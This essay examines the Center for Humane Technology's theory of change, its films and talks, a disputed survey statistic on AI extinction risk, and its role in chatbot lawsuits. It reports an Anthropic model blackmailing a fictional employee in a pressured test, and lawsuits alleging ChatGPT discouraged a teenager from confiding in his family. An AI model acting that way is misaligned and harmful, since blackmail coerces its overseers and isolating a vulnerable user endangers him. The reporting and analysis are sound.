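# The Center for Humane Technology: its theory of change and its place between AI safety and AI ethics

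## From persuading designers to changing incentives

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a US nonprofit that campaigns to change how companies design and sell digital technology. It first focused on social media and now focuses mainly on artificial intelligence. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, founded it in 2018 with two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. CHT makes a podcast, briefs public officials, proposes legislation and supports lawsuits against technology companies.

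A theory of change is a group's account of how its actions should lead to the results it wants. CHT's theory centres on incentives, meaning the rewards and penalties (profit, market share, legal cost, reputation) that steer what a company builds. Harris and his colleagues think that decent people working under bad incentives will go on making harmful products, so appeals to their decency achieve little. Harris nevertheless began in 2013 by appealing to the consciences of designers at Google.

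CHT's work on AI overlaps with that of two communities with different priorities. People in AI safety worry mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning very large or irreversible damage from AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. People in AI ethics worry mainly about present harms, the damage that AI products already do (emotional dependence, discrimination, surveillance, lost work), and about fairness and the power of AI companies. CHT's *What We Do* covers both sets of concerns, listing immediate harms alongside dangers that may emerge later.

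### The appeal to designers

Harris studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, which taught engineers how software can change people's behaviour. He then started a company called Apture, whose product let readers of a news site highlight a phrase and learn more about it. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk to Stanford students, Harris (2017) said that he wanted to help people learn and had recruited a team of 12 on that promise, but that *The Economist* was paying Apture to keep readers on its website longer. He said it took him a long time to admit the difference. Google eventually took over the company, and Harris joined the Gmail team, where he heard designers discuss how to make email more engaging but seldom whether it was doing anyone any good.

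Harris responded with a slide deck, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". The psychologist Paul Marsden later published the text as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris described five human weaknesses that software can exploit. For example, people are bad at forecasting how long a "quick look" will take, and they find unpredictable rewards hard to resist. Slot machines hold their players with such rewards, and pulling down a screen to check for new email has a similar effect. He wanted Google to bundle notifications into digests by default, make temptations slightly harder to act on, and set up a design ethics team like the one it already had for visual style.

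At this stage, Harris was trying to persuade Google's designers with a moral appeal backed by psychology. He thought start-ups were too small to matter. Google set the notification standards on more than half the world's mobile phones, and he believed it had "fortunate incentives", since a search engine makes money by answering people's questions and letting them get on with their lives. Yet the same slides already contained the later diagnosis, although he exempted Google from it. They described an arms race in which successful products exploit psychological weaknesses and cannot stop without giving up growth.

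Harris told the Stanford audience that he had sent the deck to about ten colleagues (fifty in a later telling) and that 450 people had it open at once the next day. An executive let him study the ethics of persuasion, which he did for three years as a "design ethicist". He left in 2016, and Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* attributes his departure to feeling limited in what he could change.

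Outside Google, Harris worked on Time Well Spent, a nonprofit initiative that, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, sought rapid, coordinated change among technology companies through public advocacy, design standards, design education and policy recommendations. By November 2017 he had given up on asking the worst offenders to change. When a student asked how to get Snapchat to drop its "streaks", a count of consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages, Harris answered that nobody can talk a company out of its business model. He now counted Google's YouTube among the companies that had to capture attention. He proposed to "go up a level", either to firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, which control the devices and do not depend on attention in the same way, or to governments. He had just as little faith in self-discipline, and compared telling people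 to manage their relationship with their phones to telling someone who is losing badly at chess to manage their relationship with chess.

Within months, the companies announced changes to their products. On January 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts from friends and family, and that time on the site would probably fall. In its results for 2017, Facebook (2018) quoted him as saying that the company was already showing fewer viral videos "to make sure people's time is well spent". These changes had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. The Next Web (2018) reported Google's changes on May 8. Google's *Technology for today's world* described a dashboard of phone use for Android, time limits for individual apps, and a YouTube setting that bundles notifications into one daily digest. On June 4, Apple's *iOS 12 introduces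 new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018) announced Screen Time, which included activity reports, app limits, and controls for parents.

A biography of Harris on Deutsche Telekom's website presents all of this as the adoption of his ideas. Zuckerberg's phrase was the movement's name, and the notification digest closely resembles a proposal in the 2013 slides. But YouTube offered as an option what Harris had asked to be the default. Most of the phone tools were also optional. They measured use and let the owner set a limit, but did not change the apps or how their makers earned money. Facebook did change its product, but a vice president, John Hegeman, said that advertising would be unaffected, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018). Advertising had brought in $39.9 billion of the company's $40.7 billion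 revenue in 2017. The changes therefore left in place what Harris himself saw as the cause of the problem.

### Systems change

CHT opened in 2018 with much the same audience in mind. How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024) describes CHT's original aim as educating technology leaders and policymakers. In April 2019 CHT gathered more than three hundred people in San Francisco. Longreads' *Can Tech Become Ethical If It Learns to Be Mindful First* (2019) reports that the guests included co-founders of Pinterest, Craigslist and Apple, and vice-presidents of Google and Facebook. CHT was still trying to persuade insiders, but as one effort among several.

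Harris explained the wider strategy in December 2020 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). The episode, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media companies* (Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2020), came out soon after the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* had made Tristan Harris famous. Wiblin asked whether CHT was trying to convince companies, policymakers or the public. Harris said it was working on all three together, which he called "systems change", because each depends on the others. He said policymakers will not act until a majority of the public wants something done, but "you can't just raise awareness by itself", because public alarm changes nothing without policy.

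Harris took the framework from Donella Meadows, a systems theorist who listed twelve places to intervene in a system and ranked them by power. She ranked parameters, such as the size of a tax or subsidy, near the bottom. The paradigm, meaning the shared assumptions from which a system's goals and rules arise, ranked near the top. Harris placed much of CHT's work at the paradigm level. He wanted to overturn the assumption that people's clicks reveal what they want. He pointed out that drivers slow down to stare at a car crash, so if platforms treat attention as preference, it would follow that people want car crashes. As long as regulators and engineers accept that assumption, they have no reason to think a heavily used product is harmful.

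In the same interview, he gave his clearest reasons for thinking individual tools inadequate. A teenager who deletes Instagram loses touch with classmates who still organise their social lives there. He compared browser extensions that block feeds to hazmat suits for people living beside a leaking nuclear plant. He therefore proposed remedies that would affect the companies' revenue and costs. Congress could forbid behavioural advertising on any very large platform and require it to charge subscriptions, with a subsidised basic version for those who could not pay. Engineers interviewing for jobs at Facebook could ask what the company was doing about its business model. Wiblin and Harris note that Facebook had already had to raise salaries to attract the recruits it wanted, which suggests that a bad reputation can raise a company's costs.

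Meadows's ranking is a guide drawn from experience with systems, and nobody has measured whether changing paradigms has more effect than changing rules for social media. A change of paradigm is also hard to observe, so campaigners who seek one can claim progress for years while products stay the same. Harris seems to have seen this danger, since he also insisted on policy. The original appeal to designers survives mostly as a course for technologists, and the Center for Humane Technology still counts people trained in ethical design among its results.

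### The calls from the AI labs

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris said that people inside the major AI companies telephoned him in January 2023. They had seen GPT-4, which OpenAI would release that March, and told him that the race between the labs was out of control. They asked him to use his connections in Washington and "wake up the institutions". Harris told Talk Easy that it felt like hearing from Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb.

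The callers are anonymous and the story rests on his word, though it fits what CHT said at the time. In its podcast episode *The AI Dilemma* (March 24, 2023), CHT said it was passing on what people closest to the risks inside the labs had been telling it. If the account is right, insiders of the kind Harris had tried to persuade ten years earlier were already convinced but still could not slow their employers down, so CHT's theory of change now had to target governments and the public.

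CHT calls their predicament a multipolar trap. It is more commonly called a race dynamic, in which each competitor cuts corners because it expects to lose to rivals who do. Harris's simple example is autoplaying video. A platform that switches autoplay off loses viewers to one that leaves it on, so only a rule that binds every platform will work. He applies the same reasoning to Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. If it releases weaker models more slowly, its caution protects nobody, because it loses customers, investors and its say in policy discussions.

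The Center for Humane Technology's *Impact and Story* calls this "the same diagnosis" applied to a new technology. That is true of the competition between companies, though the prize has changed, but less true of the business model. In 2017 Harris had told students that companies are on the side of the people who pay them, and in 2020 he favoured compulsory subscriptions. Many people now pay for chatbot subscriptions, yet CHT still considers chatbots dangerous. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, its policy director, Camille Carlton, gives a reason that doesn't depend on advertising. She argues that intimate conversations supply data that improve the models, and that better models bring market dominance. She calls the result a "race to intimacy", and it explains CHT's concern with anthropomorphic design, which makes a chatbot seem human, for example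 through first-person speech or displays of feeling.

### Clarity, incentives and the links between them

CHT now describes its theory of change as a loop with two parts, "creating clarity" and "transforming incentives". Clarity means public understanding of the incentives behind a technology, which CHT treats as the first step to changing them. It works to transform incentives through policy work, litigation and large public campaigns.

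The *AI Roadmap*, a report CHT released in 2026, sets out seven principles and, for each, changes in norms, laws and product design. Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at CHT, explained in the roadmap interview how the three reinforce one another. A shift in norms strengthens public demand for legal protection. Laws create accountability, which pushes companies towards safer design. Safer products then change what people expect from technology, which shifts norms again. In his main example, the norm is that AI is a product and that its maker, rather than its user, is responsible for the harm it does. Law can turn that norm into a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A company facing such a duty has a financial reason to add safeguards, much as carmakers install seatbelts and airbags.

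Laid end to end, the theory makes five claims:

1. Films, podcasts and briefings give large numbers of people clarity.
2. People who have clarity act on it as voters, customers or employees.
3. Their pressure produces laws and court rulings.
4. Those rulings and laws make harmful design cost more than it earns, for all competitors at once.
5. Companies redesign their products, and the harm falls.

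Audience figures can support only the first claim. Harris himself doubted that understanding leads to action when he said that awareness was not enough, and he now answers that people must also know that others see the problem. He describes this as "clarity that will create agency," but a person can understand a race and still conclude that nothing will stop it. Harris and Raskin spend much of the roadmap interview arguing against that feeling of inevitability. When laws do pass, other campaigners have usually pushed for them too, so CHT's contribution is hard to isolate. Whether a law changes design depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the law covers every serious competitor, including those abroad. The last claim needs evidence that the design caused the harm. Public pressure can also fail to change incentives, as it did in 2018, when it led to new products and slogans but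 did not change what the companies were paid for.

### A reform that Silicon Valley could welcome

The writers Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel made that complaint in *The Guardian* in 2018, calling Harris and his allies "tech humanists". According to Elektor Magazine's *Silicon Valley will not save us from our smartphone addiction*, they argued that adjusting the interface would leave the fundamental problems alone, because manipulative design is a symptom of something larger. The industry could welcome that kind of reform and was helping to pay for it. CHT also had staff from the technology world, and its supporters included a co-inventor of the "like" button. Another critic, writing for In These Times, called the industry's contrition a business opportunity.

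Facebook's figures gave them some support. In the last quarter of 2017, when its changes cut time on the site by about 5%, the average price of an advertisement rose 43%, according to Marketing Dive. Pulse Kenya's *Facebook Chief Tries to Soothe Wall Street Over Changes to Sites* reported that Zuckerberg assured analysts that people who care about what they are looking at are willing to see advertisements along with it. The price rise probably had several causes, and the design change may not have been one of them, but Facebook could still make more money while its users spent a little less time on the site.

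The criticism is a little unfair to Harris's analysis, since he had publicly blamed the advertising model months earlier, but it is fair to his remedies. Apart from mentioning governments, he offered the Stanford students only better home screens, better notifications and more use of voice assistants.

The later turn to liability partly answers this criticism, because companies resist it. In one of the chatbot cases that CHT has supported, Character.AI argued that its product's output was protected speech, and Carlton and Furlong describe an industry campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws. Making companies pay for harm addresses the larger problem if that problem is that harmful design is profitable. But if the problem is that a few companies own the systems everyone else depends on, damages don't change who owns them, and the richest companies can most easily afford to pay. CHT's roadmap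 also aims to keep AI from concentrating power in a few companies, but that would take competition law, public ownership, or another tool that changes who is in control.

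## Changing what the public believes: films, talks and a movement

In January 2023, people in the AI labs asked Harris for help. His first thought was that a thousand others had already spent a decade on AI safety and governance. But their policy papers had not turned into policy, he told the podcaster Sam Harris (no relation) in April 2026, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. So he and Raskin went directly to the public and its leaders, first with a talk and later with a part in a film.

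### Common knowledge

Tristan Harris's argument starts from incentives. He often quotes the investor Charlie Munger: "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." He thinks it is a myth that nobody can know where a technology is heading, and he thinks the myth serves those who want to go as fast as possible. Social media companies earned money by holding attention, so he expected shorter videos, more extreme content and angrier politics. He told Sam Harris that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened," then added that he meant the direction and not every detail.

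The smaller claim is safer because incentives show which way a company will push, but not how far it will get or what might stop it. People can also misread incentives, as Harris did when he exempted Google from his diagnosis in 2013. He also blames social media for the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetimes, but that is a causal claim, and it can't be tested by looking at a company's business model.

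The next step is common knowledge. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose most members of Congress privately think the AI race is dangerous, but each believes that voters and colleagues don't care, so none of them will work on a bill that looks sure to fail. If they learned that they were a majority, they could act without changing their minds about AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *Bringing Clarity to the Public* presents a version of this idea to ordinary users with the slogan "It's Not Just You." On this view, a film can change politics even if it tells its viewers little new.

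Harris's model is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He says everyone already knew what an atomic bomb did but avoided thinking about it until the film made them face it. In his telling, President Reagan was depressed for weeks after watching it. After Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik, the White House sent the director a note saying the film had helped.

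The historical record supports only part of this. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country needed a deterrent as well as peace. The director, Nicholas Meyer, later called the White House message a myth. The Reykjavik meeting came three years after the broadcast, when the Soviet Union had a new leader, and it ended without an agreement. The film may well have affected Reagan's mood, but its history is weak evidence that films produce treaties. Around 100 million Americans also watched *The Day After* on the same evening, so each viewer could assume that the neighbours were watching too, and that advantage is hard to repeat.

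### Three campaigns

*The Social Dilemma* came out on Netflix in September 2020, and 38 million households watched it in the first 28 days. Its message was that social media companies sell their users' attention and use algorithms to manipulate them. In its acted scenes, three men in a control room play the algorithm. The film's call to action was vague. Several of the people interviewed wanted regulation, and during the closing credits they gave household tips such as turning off notifications.

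Harris and Raskin aimed *The AI Dilemma* at a smaller audience. They interviewed what Harris calls the top 100 people in AI, turned the interviews into a talk, and gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Center for Humane Technology dates the recorded version to March 9, 2023, and counts 3.6 million views. In the talk, they argued that companies were repeating the mistakes of social media with a far more powerful technology, and they called for a moratorium on deploying new models to the public. On March 24, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, they made a similar case in *The New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune (2023) quoted their warning that irresponsible use of AI threatened the "foundations of our society".

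*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. CHT did not make it, but its producers say that Harris approached them after the release of ChatGPT and that they chose the subject after watching *The AI Dilemma*. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and asks his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. He hears first from people who fear catastrophe and then from optimists, before turning to the race between the companies. Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that the film omits a critical point: new cancer drugs cannot prevent an engineered pandemic, which could destroy the world in which those drugs matter.

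The film ends with Harris's call to action and a code that viewers can scan. The Center for Humane Technology's page *The AI Doc* invites them to join the Human Movement, a campaign for the seven principles in CHT's roadmap, and lists allied groups. The principles range from a duty of care to international limits on AI. The page names no bill or candidate, although the film opened seven months before the midterm elections.

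Few people saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema. It earned $1,271,825 over two weeks in 786 American theaters, according to The Numbers, which would be about 127,000 admissions at $10 a ticket. On the opening weekend it averaged $822 per theater, or about 27 tickets a day at that price, and takings fell 61% on the second weekend. Its total audience is larger because it went to home video on April 14 and later to the streaming service Peacock.

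Rotten Tomatoes records favourable reviews of *The AI Doc* from 89% of 53 critics and calls the film a balanced inquiry. The critic Ty Burr thought it useful but said that "it doesn't go nearly far enough", and Chuck Bowen thought Roher and Tyrell had made no case for trusting the people who run the AI companies.

### "Half" of 700 researchers

In *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin said three times that half of more than 700 top academics and researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, or from human inability to control it. Harris repeated the statistic in his podcast, on NBC and in the *New York Times* article. On Twitter he illustrated it with a crashed airplane and wrote that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma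 Seeks To Mislead You*.

The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 replies (17%), some of them partial. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. The table shows the questions related to extinction, with the results of a larger survey the group ran in 2023.

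| What AI Impacts asked people to estimate | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% |
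| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% |
| Chance that AI advances cause the same within 100 years | not asked | | 655 | 5% |

The often-quoted 48% belongs to the first row and is the share of respondents in 2022 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. A quarter of respondents gave it no chance. CHT's mention of "human inability to control" AI matches the third row, where the median was 10%, so about half of the 162 respondents, or 81, answered 10% or higher. Weiss-Blatt took that count from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and objected to describing 81 people as "half of all AI researchers".

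The small count matters less than it seems to, because AI Impacts assigned the question at random. The 162 people who answered represent the 738 respondents as a polling sample represents voters, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. CHT also referred to the people surveyed, at least in the talk, and not to all AI researchers. But it cited the size of the whole survey for a question that fewer than a quarter of respondents had answered. It also reduced "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to everyone dying, though humanity could be disempowered and still alive. Harris could have made nearly the same claim by citing the first question, which 559 people answered.

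That figure had dropped by the following year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the three questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the share ranged from 41% to 51%. The 51% must belong to the question about losing control, since no other had a median as high as 10%. "Half" is therefore accurate for only one of the four wordings.

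In both years, respondents rated extinction through loss of control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI by any route, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be chance, because different people had answered the two questions, but the gap appeared again in 2023 with several times as many answers. The phrasing probably raised the estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of these questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors* cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't measure how large it is.

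Weiss-Blatt also suspected bias, because AI Impacts has ties to organisations that worry about extinction. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good support for the 5% figure, but weaker support for the claim that half of researchers say 10%, which depends on the more worried half of the answers.

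Newer surveys have asked different questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This does not contradict AI Impacts, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something likelier, but it does make extinction a poor summary of what the field worries about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts thought that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophes included outcomes far less severe than extinction, such as a financial loss of $100 billion.

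### Alarm and hype

The journalist Steven Levy heard the talk and responded in WIRED with "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that he compared the tone of *The Social Dilemma* to that of *Reefer Madness*, a notoriously overwrought film about marijuana. He agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI but, in a line quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, objected that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse."

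Harris had defended his tone in 2020, arguing that early warnings had to be loud. That is reasonable when nobody is listening, but by March 2023 he could publish in *The New York Times* and brief officials in Washington. The need to be loud also doesn't excuse a misquoted survey. He also rejects the word "doomer". He told Sam Harris that someone who worries about a nuclear plant melting down is a safety person. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), he says that seeing the risks clearly is the opposite of doom, because people can then choose something else.

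Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, has a different objection. In a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", he coined "criti-hype" for critics who, as Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice*, take the extravagant claims of developers and executives at face value. Such critics frighten the public with the same powers that companies advertise to investors. *The Social Dilemma* fits the description well. Harris said in the film that two billion people would have thoughts they "didn't intend to have" because of designers' decisions, which is close to what a platform would like advertisers to believe. In *The AI Dilemma*, he and Raskin called the new models "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay creature brought to life in Jewish folklore. Vinsel said of the *New York Times* article that Harris and Harari "bloviate free of empirical inquiry".

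Harris has been more right than his critics about the power of AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. A month after their paper appeared, Anthropic held back a model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anyone who told the public in 2023 to expect little from these systems misled them more than Harris did. But a powerful technology isn't necessarily uncontrollable, and Vinsel's demand for evidence applies to each further step in the argument.

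Weiss-Blatt checked several such steps in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). In the film, Roher asks whether anybody had taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, as it did in one experiment. Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher whom she links to Palisade Research and CHT, answers that "it learned to do that on its own." She objects that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. The omission matters because viewers who don't know about the pressure cannot judge how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use, though Ladish could reply that pressuring a model is different from teaching it.

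She also disputes the film's claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, because consumer protection, civil rights and many other laws already cover AI. The slogan is false if it means that AI companies operate outside the law, but her list of laws does not show that anyone had to inspect a model before its release, which is presumably the slogan's point. She faults Karen Hao, a journalist in the film, on the water that data centers use. Hao had to correct a figure in her own book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

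Weiss-Blatt is not always careful herself. She writes that Harris has argued against looking to AI for help with cancer, but in the quotation she gives, he says only that he would refuse a bargain in which AI cured his mother and everybody died a year later. Her point about his place in the film is better supported. He seems to stand between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, but CHT had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups with that concern.

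### What watching changes

CHT says that *The AI Dilemma* informed briefings to governors, pushed safety teams inside the companies to work harder, and brought concepts such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation. The last claim is doubtful, because newspapers had written about an AI arms race for years. CHT's page on the talk gives no evidence for the effect on safety teams. The best-documented result is *The AI Doc*, because its producers say the talk gave them their subject. But that doesn't show whether the talk or the film changed what viewers believe or do.

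Polls do not settle the question. In July 2023, four months after the talk, YouGov found that 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But since the talk, GPT-4 had come out, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement in exactly those words. The result also casts some doubt on raising awareness as a strategy, because most voters already agreed and Congress had not yet acted. Harris could answer that he would expect this when people share a belief without knowing that others hold it too.

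Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a comparable event that did not involve CHT. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin then challenged him with questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked its own questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

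So a single evening can change newcomers' views, at least for the length of the event. But this audience had chosen to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already thought the risk should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, one of its two researchers was the speaker, and nobody followed up to see whether the change had lasted or whether anyone had written to a politician. The survey also had no question about what attendees thought other people believe, and Harris's argument depends on that. CHT could test the argument by asking viewers of its next film, and similar people who had not seen it, how many of their fellow citizens they think share their worry, then asking both groups again some months later.

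## Changing what companies are liable for: lawsuits and legislation

CHT's second approach is to change what companies are liable for. A judgment in one family's lawsuit can make a profitable design unprofitable, without millions of people having to change their minds. In *Areas of Work*, CHT argues that AI companies "face little deterrence" against rushing out risky products as long as it is unsettled what they owe the people they harm.

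### How a lawsuit enters a design decision

Product liability law holds a maker responsible for the harm its defective product causes. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Strict liability developed for physical goods and does not cover services. Someone who sues an accountant over bad advice has to prove negligence, meaning that the accountant took less than reasonable care. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to chatbots. A chatbot resembles a car in that a company sells one design to millions of people, but the user receives a conversation rather than a physical object.

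If a chatbot is a product, the family must show that it was defective. Under one common test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, argue that a safer design was feasible. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

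The family must also show that the defect caused the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant had reason to expect it. OpenAI makes a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to sustain when the company has months of messages in which a user talks about killing himself.

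A company that expects such lawsuits can estimate what they will cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature makes a chatbot more affectionate and earns its maker $30 million. The company's lawyers see a 20% chance of paying $200 million in damages. The expected cost is $40 million, so the company drops the feature. But if the company's assets are worth only $32 million, a court can't collect more than that, so the expected cost falls to $6.4 million and the company keeps the feature. Even with a 90% chance of losing, the company would keep the feature, because the expected cost would be $28.8 million, still less than the feature earns.

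CHT would rather companies redesign their products than withdraw them. So suppose the company could also spend $10 million on safeguards that cut the chance of paying damages to 5%.

| Choice | Expected profit if the company can pay in full | Expected profit if it owns only $32 million |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature | $0 | $0 |
| Keep it unchanged | −$10 million | $23.6 million |
| Keep it and add safeguards | $10 million | $18.4 million |

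The richer company buys the safeguards and the poorer one doesn't. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The richer company may also skip the safeguards if few victims sue. If only a quarter of the families who could win a lawsuit bring one, the company expects to make $20 million without the safeguards and $17.5 million with them. Publicity can therefore raise a company's costs directly, because families are unlikely to sue if they have never heard of a chatbot lawsuit.

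### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become dependent on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* lists her claims, including strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She argued that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, marketed them to children, and failed to provide meaningful safeguards when her son spoke of suicide.

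Garcia also sued Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google had rehired both men in August 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Fortune, 2025). Google denied any part in developing the app.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. If the court had agreed, most of the case would have ended before Garcia's lawyers could demand internal documents, and other AI companies would have had a strong defence to copy.

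On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all the claims go ahead, including the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says the judge concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed to count as speech. But she wrote only that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the speech defence again later. She also treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction gives CHT a legal reason, in addition to its psychological ones, to focus on anthropomorphic design.

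CHT's *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI overstates the ruling too. It says the judge "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case, but piercing the veil means making owners pay a company's debts, and this case never got that far.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The court filings did not disclose the terms and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The parties settled before any jury had decided whether the app was defective or any appeals court had ruled on whether its output was speech.

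CHT says in *Policy in Action* that it "helped launch" this case and the one against OpenAI. It was an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. It taught them how the app worked, researched its design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots, and helped frame the argument that competition between AI companies had led to a product with few safeguards. It also publicised Garcia's case, and counted more than 150 news stories by June 2025. CHT was neither a party nor Garcia's legal representative, and it does not say that it paid for the lawsuit or testified in it. It had the same consulting role in a second suit against Character.AI, according to the lawyers' press release.

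In October 2025, Character.AI raised its minimum age from 13 to 18. Tech Justice Law Project's *Ensuring AI Safety* notes that this followed Garcia's lawsuit, further lawsuits, and investigations by state attorneys general. Given these combined pressures, nobody can say how much the first case contributed. But the company acted before any court had ordered it to pay anything, which is consistent with a response to expected damages.

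### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for homework the previous September. On August 26, 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Like Garcia, they claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They say ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and kept the conversation going while OpenAI's systems flagged more and more of his messages for self-harm.

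OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its formal answer that November, it said that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury could take those messages as proof that the safeguards worked, or that ChatGPT had detected the danger a hundred times and still continued the conversations.

CHT had a shorter role in the Raines' case. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI, CHT advised the family's lawyers on the technology "on the launch of the case" and promoted the story in the media, with appearances on NBC News, Fox News and *The Daily Show*. The case study does not mention funding either.

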